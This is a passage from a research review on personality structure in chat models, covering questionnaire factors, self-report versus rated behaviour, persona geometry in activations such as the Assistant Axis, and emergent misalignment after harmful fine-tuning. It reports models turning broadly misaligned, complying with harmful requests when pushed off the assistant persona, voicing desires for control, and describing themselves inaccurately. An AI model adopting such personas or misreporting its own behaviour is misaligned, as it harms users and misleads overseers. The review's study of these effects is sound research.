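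Models from the same company can lie far apart on PC1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54, while scores across all models ranged from −10.34 for GPT-5.4 Pro to 8.05 for Cohere's small Command R7B. This makes it unlikely that companies deliberately train for a particular position.

Plisiecki and colleagues call PC1 the "Pinocchio dimension" because they think it partly reflects how readily a model claims inner experience. They tested this by asking the models to answer as a typical human would. If some models answer that they have no mental images because they are AI systems, they should still answer that a typical person has them, so answers should vary less between models. The variance between models fell by about 61% on a typical item. It fell much more on some items about experience, such as hearing a voice in one's mind while reading, but also on items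 about curiosity and persistence.

They then gave each model a score that weighted items by how much the disagreement had fallen. This score correlated at 0.86 with PC1, which is less impressive than it seems because both scores use the same neutral answers. Disagreement also fell on so many items that the weighted score may be close to a measure of how much a model tends to choose high numbers.

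For a more independent test, three psychology students rated 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers:

- how much the item concerns inner life
- how much it describes observable behaviour
- whether it expresses beliefs about other people or the world
- how far it depends on human bodies and social life
- how pleasant or unpleasant its content is
- how favourably agreement would portray the respondent

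For the 289 items with enough data, the researchers used these ratings to predict each item's correlation with PC1. With the other properties held constant, items about inner life had more positive correlations (a standardised coefficient of 0.23) and socially desirable items had more negative ones (−0.41). Models with high PC1 scores therefore tended to accept statements about inner experience and unflattering statements. Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variance in correlations across items, which does not mean they explain 22.1% of the differences between models. The raters barely agreed about which items depended on human life, so controlling for this property cannot rule out that models reject some items because those items presuppose a body or a family.

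A tendency to agree could explain part of the same pattern. Nearly all models may accept flattering statements, while only those that agree with almost anything accept unflattering ones. The items most strongly correlated with PC1 are some evidence for this. The item about feeling overwhelmed when upset has a strong positive correlation and the item about being hurt by criticism has a strong negative one, although a model that claims the first feeling should probably claim the second. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations, including the one about criticism, come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire on sensitivity to threat and reward. The original questionnaire uses 1 for "very true for me" and 4 for "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept that order, a negative correlation means that models high on PC1 agree with these items too. PC1 would then look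 more like a tendency to agree with personal statements, and the coefficients for inner life and desirability would need recalculating.

### What happens when each questionnaire becomes one score

The size of PC1 also depends on how each questionnaire was scored before the main analysis. For each questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues took the first factor or component of the models' answers and used its weights to give every model one score. They standardised these 45 scores and ran the PCA on them. This prevents a 100-item questionnaire from counting twenty times as much as a five-item one, but it keeps only one dimension per questionnaire. The six HEXACO traits, for example, become a single component that accounts for 28.9% of the variance in the questionnaire's items.

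A first component favours whatever runs through all the items. Suppose that each questionnaire has 50 items, ten for each of five unrelated traits, and that no two questionnaires measure the same traits. A general tendency to agree accounts for 30% of the variance in every answer, the relevant trait for another 30%, and noise for the remaining 40%. The first component weights all the items equally, so the variance of a questionnaire's total score is

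50² × 0.3 + 5 × 10² × 0.3 + 50 × 0.4 = 750 + 150 + 20 = 920

The three terms come from the general tendency, the five traits and noise. The general tendency now accounts for 750/920, or 82%, of the variance because it adds up over all 50 items, while each trait adds up over only ten. Scores from any two questionnaires correlate at 0.82, and PC1 explains about 82% of the variance in 45 such scores. In a PCA of the individual answers, PC1 would have explained about 30%.

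The 47.1% is therefore a share of the variance in 45 summaries, and the same dimension could explain much less of the variance in the models' answers. The scoring alone doesn't account for the dimension, because PC1 would have explained only about 8% of the variance if the first factors were unrelated. But the scoring hid any narrower traits on which the models also differ. Some summaries also rest on very little data. For example, only two models gave usable answers to a questionnaire on coping with stress, so the researchers entered zeros for the other 48.

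### Five factors in questions about assistants

Contreras wrote 300 new items about things chat models do, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. The wording avoids inner states, using "I tend to" rather than "I feel". Of the items, 240 are statements to agree or disagree with and 60 are scenarios with four possible responses. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

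A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five factors. Contreras named them responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference (following instructions and withholding judgement), guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (originality and confidence) and verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help). The models also answered questions about the Big Five, but none of the five factors had a clear counterpart there. No correlation between the two sets of traits remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

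The factors from runs 1–15 matched those from runs 16–30 with a φ of at least 0.957. Both halves came from the same 25 models, so the match shows that the factors are stable across runs but not whether another 25 models would yield them. The confirmatory fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.646 even when items could load on several factors. The two results are compatible because the same loadings can recur in every run and still leave much of the correlation between items unexplained. The CFI also tends to be low when each factor has many items, and it rose to 0.813 in a version with six items per factor.

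The number of factors was partly a matter of judgement. Parallel analysis suggested 19, but Contreras attributed most of these to small effects of the test method and chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors. Those five explain 31.2% of the item variance, and the largest explains 8.0%.

The scoring key suggests that agreement bias affects these factors too. Disagreeing with any of the 29 responsiveness items or 26 deference items raises a model's score on that factor, while agreeing raises its score on every guardedness and boldness item. The responsiveness items include both following instructions exactly as stated and treating them as a mere starting point, so a model can gain points by rejecting both. Across models, responsiveness correlated at −0.63 with boldness and 0.43 with deference, and deference correlated at −0.64 with guardedness. A general tendency to agree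 would produce all three signs. It can't explain everything, because it should also make responsiveness and guardedness clearly negatively correlated, and they were not.

Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree with items may inflate the factors' consistency, but reports only small differences within each factor between items originally written in opposite directions. That check helps little for these four factors, because their items all count in the same direction and a tendency to agree therefore shifts both groups equally.

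### Why one dimension and five factors can coexist

Plisiecki and colleagues found one dominant dimension and Contreras found five factors of similar size, but they analysed different questions. Human questionnaires ask about loneliness, bodily symptoms and mental images, so models can differ in whether they accept that such questions apply to them. Contreras removed almost all such content. A model that denies having feelings can still answer a statement about adding disclaimers, so a dimension separating models that claim inner experience from those that don't has little chance to appear.

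The two analyses also treated shared variance differently. Plisiecki and colleagues first combined the items of each questionnaire, which strengthens a general tendency, and then used unrotated components. Contreras analysed individual statements and rotated the factors, which spreads a general tendency across several factors, as in the earlier example of warmth and diligence. Correlations between the factors may then be the only remaining sign of it.

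Neither study settles how many dimensions distinguish chat models. To compare the studies properly, researchers would have to give both sets of items to the same models and analyse the answers in the same way. They would also have to balance the items for each trait, so that agreement indicates the trait on half of them and disagreement indicates it on the other half.

### Self-report and behaviour

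Personality questionnaires for humans are useful partly because they predict what people do. To test whether models' self-descriptions also predict their behavior, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model can answer with firm opinions or a neutral list. Each model answered every request five times, which produced 2,500 answers in total. On the five traits, 151 people rated 300 of the answers, and three language models rated all 2,500.

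| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and judge ratings | Human and judge ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People and judge models largely agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports had almost no relation to the human ratings. The mean correlation was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the human ratings pulls these correlations toward zero, but after correcting for it, four of the five correlations were still between −0.18 and 0.26.

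The mismatch between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings is clearest for guardedness, because people rated that trait more reliably than any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

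Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 rises to 0.71 after correction, although with only 25 models the uncorrected interval includes zero. But self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

A structure that recurs in models' self-descriptions may therefore not exist in their behaviour. Post-training could cause this by teaching each model to describe itself consistently without making it behave as described. The questionnaire would still pass the usual checks, which only compare answers with other answers. Earlier self-reports could have failed because the questionnaires asked about human traits, but that explanation is much weaker here because Contreras's items describe the behaviour of chat models.

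The format of the questions may explain some of the gap. The 25 models' rankings on statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same twelve topics, with a mean correlation of −0.07. A model's answers on a five-point scale may therefore not predict even its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same topic. Lin describes a more extreme case, in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that GPT models had seemed to hold. The behavioural test was also small, with only twenty requests for five traits. On the four requests about guardedness, the correlation with self-report was 0.35, but this estimate is too uncertain to count as a positive result.

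Replacing self-report with a judge model's ratings avoids only some of these problems. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at 0.18 with people's, and the correlation with the judges remained after controlling for length and formatting. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant in a single test, but it could mean that self-reports and judge ratings reflect an idea of a helpful assistant that people don't share. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. A judge model also filters the answers used to compute a persona vector, so a verbosity vector could partly encode answer length.

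## The geometry of prompted personas in activations

Researchers can use a model's activations to compare characters without asking the model to describe itself. Lu and colleagues had three open models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) play hundreds of characters. They averaged the activations for each character and ran a PCA on the averages.

### Role space

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to generate 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and five system prompts for each. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model marked each answer as fully in the role, partly in it (for instance, still identifying as an AI) or not in it.

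A role vector is the average middle-layer activation over all tokens in a role's answers. Unlike a persona vector, it has no suppressed version subtracted from it. A role could have one vector from full performances and another from partial ones, each requiring at least ten answers of that kind. This left 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

Four components explained 70% of the variance among Gemma's role vectors, compared with eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. If 400 vectors pointed in random directions, it would take more than 200 components to explain as much. But activations from real text vary mostly along a few directions whatever the text is about, so that baseline is easy to beat. A fairer baseline would use several hundred average activations from answers that differ in subject or format but not in character. A few dimensions suffice in all three models, but the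 number varies almost fivefold between them.

On 18,777 ordinary assistant answers to real users, the role components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects content and syntax.

To compare models with different coordinates, they measured how closely each role vector aligned with a component and correlated these loadings between models. For PC1, the correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans lie at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. For PC2, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama. In both models, this component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. Gemma's PC2 separates informal roles from systematic ones, and its correlations with the other two were below 0.61.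 For PC3, Qwen and Llama correlated at 0.56, and neither correlated strongly with Gemma.

The later components may agree better than these figures suggest. When two components explain similar amounts of variance, a small change in the data can mix them. Gemma's first ten components could therefore span nearly the same space as Qwen's even if the individual components differ. Rotating the two sets of loadings into alignment before comparing them would test this.

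However, the agreement on PC1 may come partly from the shared prompts. All three models received the same instructions, and any model is likely to write lyrically when told to play a bard. Researchers could run the same PCA on sentence embeddings of the answers, which represent only the text, to see how much of PC1 comes from writing style.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also had the models answer the questions as themselves, either without a system prompt or with a neutral one. The average activation for these default answers lay almost at the end of PC1, only 3% of the roles' range away from the extreme. On the next nine components it was between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearer end. PC1 therefore seems to measure similarity to the default assistant. They then defined this direction without PCA:

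Assistant Axis = mean(default answers) − mean(fully in-role vectors)

The cosine between this axis and PC1, the direction along which the roles differ most, was above 0.60 at every layer of all three models and above 0.71 at the middle layers. This alignment is the interesting result, because anyone can compute such a contrast for any chat model.

In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3, PC1 did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others, and the default answers did not lie at one end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis as a contrast. The way they built the data may also have made PC1 match this distinction more closely in the other models. Partial performances include answers in which the model still calls itself an AI, and full performances do not, so putting both kinds of vector into one PCA adds variance along that difference. Repeating the analysis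 with only the full performances would show how large this effect is.

In one experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then made a harmful request. The further the first answer lay from the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis, the more often the model complied. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis explains roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Angels and demons lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers, so the axis is not a scale from good to evil. Some other direction must distinguish the two roles, possibly one that explains little variance among 275 mostly harmless roles.

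Lu and colleagues also tracked the models through conversations of up to 15 turns, in which another model played the user. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis during coding help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. So the axis that separates roles can also be used to measure changes within one conversation. However, the researchers projected the conversations onto an existing axis. They would have to run a separate PCA on the turns to learn whether traits that distinguish a villain from a teacher also rise and fall together in one assistant.

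Part of this structure seems to predate chat training. Lu and colleagues fed the answers written by Gemma's chat version into its base model and repeated the PCA. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. Because both versions processed the same text, the result shows that the base model already represents the differences between these characters, but not that it would play them in the same way. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that individual persona directions also form during pretraining.

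### Trait space and the Big Five

Lu and colleagues repeated the study with 240 traits instead of roles, this time using the contrast method for persona vectors. Gemma and Qwen needed four components to explain 70% of the variance, and Llama needed seven. The table gives examples of traits at each end, from Qwen and Llama, and the correlations of the loadings between models.

| Component | One end | Other end | Qwen and Llama | Gemma with the others |
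| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC1 | Conscientious, calm, supportive | Impulsive, temperamental, petty | Above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| PC2 | Literal, reserved, grounded | Rhetorical, metaphorical, artistic | 0.86 | Above 0.70 |
| PC3 | Empathetic, forgiving, accessible | Erudite, specialised, esoteric | 0.91 | Above 0.72 |

The second and third components recur more reliably for traits than for roles. This may be because subtracting the suppressed answers removes much of what is unrelated to the trait. The models also had almost the same 240 trait vectors, whereas the number of role vectors depended on how many full and partial performances each model produced.

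None of these components matches one of the Big Five. PC1 combines conscientiousness, emotional stability and agreeableness. PC2 includes some of the imagination associated with openness, but it also separates plain from ornate speech. The friendly end of PC3 includes both agreeable and sociable traits, and the other end includes learning, which psychologists would place under openness or intellect.

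PC1 partly resembles the general factor of personality. But people who score high on that factor are also extraverted and open, whereas "whimsical" and "goofy" lie at the undesirable end of Gemma's PC1. This placement fits a dimension of similarity to the default assistant better than one of general good character, because a lively, playful character differs from the assistant even if people would like it.

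The absence of the Big Five among the leading components is weak evidence against five traits. Lu and colleagues interpreted unrotated components, and rotation can turn a general component and a few contrasts into separate traits, as in the earlier example of warmth and diligence. The trait list, which Claude helped to write, also contains many words for style, such as "concise", "rhetorical" and "metaphorical", that would be rare in a list meant to represent the vocabulary of personality. A PCA of such a list may well find a dimension of style near the top.

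### Are Big Five directions independent?

Other researchers start from the Big Five and ask how the corresponding directions relate. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted ten persona vectors, one for each end of each trait, and described them as approximately orthogonal. If so, the model would represent five separate traits at right angles to one another. But several cosines in their own appendix are large:

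| Pair of vectors | Big Five traits | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calm and dependable | Low neuroticism, high conscientiousness | 0.75 |
| Outgoing and careless | High extraversion, low conscientiousness | 0.64 |
| Nervous and careless | High neuroticism, low conscientiousness | 0.60 |
| Calm and careless | Low neuroticism, low conscientiousness | −0.71 |

A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees, so these pairs are not "approximately orthogonal". Feng and colleagues attribute the correlations to stereotypes in the training text, such as that calm people are reliable. The pattern also matches the first trait component of Lu and colleagues. Calm and dependable characters resemble the default assistant, while nervous, careless and very outgoing ones do not. Removing the Assistant Axis from all ten vectors and recomputing the cosines would show whether it accounts for the overlap.

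Feng and colleagues defend independence by steering with two vectors at once. They kept the strength of the "outgoing" vector fixed and varied the strength of the "compassionate" vector. Ratings of agreeableness rose by 12 to 13 points out of 100, while ratings of extraversion changed by no more than 1.2 points from the baseline. This is good evidence that these two traits can change separately, but we can infer little from it about the pairs with high cosines. Steering with "nervous" alone raised nervousness by 84 points and carelessness by 15, so the overlap does affect behaviour, though weakly. Calm and dependable would be a harder test, but the unsteered model already scored 96 and 94 on them, which leaves almost no room for an increase.

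*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) likewise reports that Big Five directions are neither orthogonal nor independent, and that forcing them to be orthogonal made steering much less effective. But *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found little overlap between directions for different traits. It computed the directions by regression, which finds the combination of activation coordinates that best predicts a trait score.

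The choice of method alone can produce such a disagreement. Suppose that an activation has two coordinates, that each unit of calmness adds (1, 0.5) to it and that each unit of dependability adds (0.5, 1). Suppose also that the two traits vary independently across answers. Subtracting means gives the directions (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), whose cosine is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

A regression separates calmness from dependability by giving each coordinate a weight that cancels the other trait. Its directions are proportional to (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), with a cosine of −0.8. The traits are unrelated, yet on the same data the regression makes them look like near-opposites while the other method makes them look like near-synonyms. The cosine between trait directions is therefore a poor measure of whether the traits occur together. It is more useful for predicting what else will change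 when someone steers with one of the directions.

### Layers

Most of these results come from one layer per model, so the structure might look different in other layers. In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) looked for the layers where personas differ most. They gave three 32-layer models (Llama3-8B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct) short first-person statements that either fitted or did not fit one of 14 personas. Five of the personas were the Big Five traits, and the others were ethical and political views. For each statement, they kept the activation of the last token.

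The fitting and non-fitting statements were furthest apart in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3, the distance between the two groups for the Big Five traits grew from about 0.4 in an early layer to about 27 in the last. Activations generally get longer as layers add to the residual stream, which alone would increase this distance. But the silhouette score, which compares the gap between groups with the spread inside them, also rose from between 0.50 and 0.64 to about 0.80, so the separation is real. However, the models were only reading these statements, and a model may represent a stranger's extraversion differently from that of a character it is playing.

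Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which steering had the most effect in a narrow band of central layers and almost none in late ones. This is compatible with traits being easiest to read from the activations in later layers, because the model may already have used the trait to choose an answer by then.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured how a trait's direction changes from layer to layer. All layers of a model write to the same residual stream, so directions from different layers can be compared by cosine similarity. For six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones, the direction changed gradually in the early layers and then abruptly at one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It stayed nearly constant in the remaining layers. Some constancy is expected because whatever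 a layer adds to the stream remains unless later layers cancel it. But ordinary text did not produce the same pattern, which makes it less likely that this persistence alone explains the result.

If each trait's direction is stable across the layers after the transition, the angles between traits are stable there too, but early layers may arrange the traits differently. A direct test would correlate the pairwise cosines among a few hundred traits at one layer with those at another.

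### The argument over "persona space"

Any set of vectors spans a space, so the term "persona space" is informative only if a few dimensions organise a model's characters. Beckmann and Butlin argue that they do. A single dimension could not capture the variety of characters, while needing thousands would mean there was little structure. Lu and colleagues found 4 to 19 components, which is between these extremes. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

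*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) adds a small supporting result. Its eight vectors for styles of reasoning, such as "explorer", had an effective rank between 1.85 and 3.74, so they varied along about two to four directions. But eight vectors can span at most eight dimensions, and choosing similar styles lowers the effective rank.

Prompted roles may be too shallow to reveal the dimensions that matter. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish roles from personas, which they describe as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits. They cite work by Sturgeon and colleagues in which models convincingly played historical figures while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely intact. Emergent misalignment changed those representations more broadly. If the distinction is right, a PCA of 275 roles may mostly describe how one underlying assistant plays them, and a model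 that training has made malicious could differ from that assistant along a direction in which the roles barely vary.

The axes may also represent characters other than the model's own. Beckmann and Butlin followed Qwen 3 32B through a conversation in which it gradually came to describe itself as conscious. In one version, they held its activations near the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis while it wrote its answers. When it read the user's messages, its positions on the axis were almost the same as without this restriction. They infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user while reading and itself while writing. This evidence comes from one conversation, but it is consistent with a general space of characters that a model could apply to anyone it reads about.

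It is also unclear whether a persona has a fixed place in activation space. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, trained a classifier to detect a persona in the activations, removed the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until little was left to detect. They conclude that a persona occupies several directions. The activations they used included those for the persona instruction itself, so some of these directions may encode the instruction rather than the resulting character. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that the activation patterns of neurons associated with a personality trait could differ between situations by about as much as between distinct personalities, so a single average for "extraverted" would hide that variation.

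Beckmann and Butlin go further and propose that the space contains distinct regions, or basins, where a model tends to settle. Their clearest example is the default assistant, since moving a model away from it takes some conversational pressure. The conversations that Lu and colleagues tracked offer some evidence against this. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's next position on the Assistant Axis, which suggests a model stays in a region largely because the user keeps sending similar messages.

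Beckmann and Butlin have evidence that a model's earlier answers also help to keep its character in place. They moved the stored activations from those answers towards the Assistant end and left the text of the conversation unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times with the original activations, and a language model all ten times with the altered ones. However, a smooth space without any basins could produce the same persistence. To find basins, researchers would have to start many conversations at intermediate positions, continue them all with the same neutral messages, and see whether the positions gather in a few places.

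## Features and directions found in misaligned models

Harmful fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it behaves badly without being told to play a character, unlike a model that plays a villain on request and can return to normal in the next conversation. Misalignment may have one dominant dimension if every kind of harmful training strengthens the same features. But if insecure code, bad medical advice and swearing strengthen different features, a model can become misaligned in several distinct ways, and it is misleading to speak of a single "misaligned persona".

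### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers from any field made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not.

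To find out what had changed inside, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and worked in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and record each feature's average activation.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation rose, and keep 1,000 candidates.
3. Steer with each candidate. Keep those that make the original model misaligned when added and improve the misaligned models when subtracted, while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
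4. Read the passages on which the remaining features are most active.

Of the ten strongest features, the "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect. It is most active on speech by morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Its rise in activation separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Six of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, understatement or scathing criticism, and the remaining three relate to fiction or first-person narration.

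The mix of features depended on the training data. Obviously wrong advice strengthened features for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, and the resulting models gave more absurd answers. Subtly wrong advice strengthened the understatement feature instead. Insecure code produced the most unusual mix, and models trained on it were more likely to mention a desire for control. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with the satire feature could cause factual errors. No single feature's effects exactly matched the misbehavior of any fine-tuned model.

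These results suggest one widely shared feature plus several others present in varying amounts. The bifactor model of dark traits has the same form, with a dark core and separate factors for particular vices. However, the search favoured shared features because Wang and colleagues ranked features by their average rise across nine misaligned models, so a feature that rose sharply in only one could be left out. This is less of a concern because they also report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features.

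OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when it was rewarded for giving wrong answers, without being shown any examples to copy. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". A reward is a number and carries little information about what a malicious character is like, so the training probably drew on a character that the model could already represent.

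### The same search in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search with publicly released autoencoders for four smaller models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a version trained on good advice in the same field, so changes caused by the subject alone should cancel out.

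In all four models, harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure. The researchers read descriptions of the features, picked about 30 candidates per model and steered with them. The table compares the strongest feature in each model with the worst of its three harmful fine-tunes.

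| Model | Candidates | Induced misalignment | Strongest feature | Misaligned answers when steered | Misaligned answers after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

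In three of the models, they also steered with 50 features drawn at random from the same top 200. The random features' best rates of coherent misalignment averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates, so the effect depends on what a feature represents.

The same broad categories of features recur across models, but the strongest feature differs from model to model. Gemma 3's strongest feature resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. Gemma 2 has three strong features, and on one prompt they produced a demand for worship by the whole world, a lecture on the proper conduct of men and women, and a call to collective action. It is unclear how much these differences mean, because each model has its own autoencoder, and two autoencoders can divide the same set of characters differently. The recurrence of the categories is also less significant than it seems, because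 the researchers chose candidate features whose descriptions sounded relevant to misalignment.

Experiments that suppress misalignment give better evidence against a single dimension. If there were only one, the feature that best induces misalignment should also best remove it when subtracted. The strongest features in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed this test across the three fields. In Llama, strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant reduced the medical fine-tune's misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. Losing the assistant's character and gaining a villain's may therefore be partly separate changes. This would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that angels and demons lie about equally far from the Assistant.

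### From villains on the web to misaligned assistants

Vetter and colleagues then examined what sort of text these features respond to. Because the models' training data is not public, they sampled one million web documents from an open corpus and ranked them by the average activation of 23 features that had induced misalignment. Some features responded to descriptions of fictional villains or accounts of coercion and domination. Others responded to a mocking or cynical tone on almost any subject.

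Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, but it did not make the models coherently misaligned. For three of the features, the researchers also turned human-written documents into answers to suitable questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was then 4.6%, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32% of the time. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with less than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents gave 4.0% under the same settings, so the subject matter contributed as well as the form.

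Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role. A web page about a villain contains the character but little evidence that the assistant is a villain. They have not separated the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of language-model phrasing, so either could be responsible. The experiment also shows that a persona feature can become more active without the corresponding behaviour. In this case, the feature may simply have responded to the web-like text that the models had begun to write.

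### The case for one shared direction

Other researchers compare whole directions instead of dictionary features. Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a misalignment direction for each of several fine-tuned models by subtracting mean activations. Li and colleagues report that the cosine similarities between these directions were mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks for a shared subspace before fine-tuning and reports that removing one misalignment direction at every layer reduced misaligned answers in one model from 17% to 0.25%.

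The models behind that striking result were closely related. All were low-rank fine-tunes of one released model, trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice in the same chat format. A common direction could be specific to the starting model or to that style of data, or it could be a feature of misalignment in general. Soligo and colleagues accept that finding one effective direction does not rule out a representation with more dimensions.

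Li and colleagues tried the same kind of removal across formats. Their version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. If both directions measured one general misalignment, either removal should have lowered the rate. The two directions are almost at right angles, so the increase is hard to explain by one being the reverse of the other. This is a single pair of fine-tunes, but it is a clear counterexample to the claim that removing the same direction reduces misalignment in every fine-tune.

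Emergent misalignment seems to share part of its mechanism across datasets, even if the directions in activation space are not always alike. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified a sparse set of weights that contribute to emergent misalignment from one narrow dataset, and removed them before fine-tuning. In most cases this also reduced the misalignment caused by a different dataset, while the model could still learn the narrow task.

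### Six vectors and three clusters

J. Hunter argues most explicitly that there are several kinds of misalignment, in a draft posted on LessWrong in October 2025 under the name Megasilverfist. Hunter compared steering vectors from six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three were trained on bad advice, one each on medicine, finance and sports, and a fourth was another group's version of the medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious answers and the other on answers that were full of profanity but otherwise helpful.

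The vectors formed three pairs:

| Pair | Cosine within the pair |
| --- | --- |
| The two medical models | 0.85 |
| Finance and sports | 0.75 |
| Profanity and malice | 0.41 |

Cosines between pairs of vectors were close to zero or negative. The angle between the average medical vector and the average of the profanity and malice vectors was 100.2 degrees, a cosine of about −0.18. Hunter concludes that these are independent mechanisms with no common core.

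Six vectors are too few for that conclusion, especially when two of them come from the same kind of medical data. The draft applies several geometric tests, but they all use the same fifteen cosines, so their agreement adds little. The profanity model is also a questionable case because it was verbally aggressive but mostly kept giving useful information. Its vector may differ from the medical one only because rudeness is different from harmful advice.

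The draft is inconsistent on its main point. Its introduction describes "a dominant shared component" that explains 60–80% of the similarity structure, but its results section concludes that there is no shared core. The cosines are more consistent with the results section. The first principal component explained 48.5% of the variance, which does not imply a common factor, because three unrelated pairs of identical vectors would give almost the same figure. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the three pairs would lie in a plane, and each of its two dimensions would account for 50% of the variance.

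Steering vectors from Hunter's two models were 57–64% effective on the models trained on finance, sports and medical advice, but vectors from those models were only 12–15% effective on Hunter's. The cosine between two vectors is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry must involve something else, such as how far each model had already moved from the original. Hunter suggests that training on style produces a broader kind of misalignment. Alternatively, the profanity vector may just have added aggression to a model that was already giving dangerous advice. With a single misalignment score, this would count as successful transfer even if the two problems had nothing in common. Scoring aggression and harmful advice separately would distinguish these possibilities.

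### Why the measurements disagree

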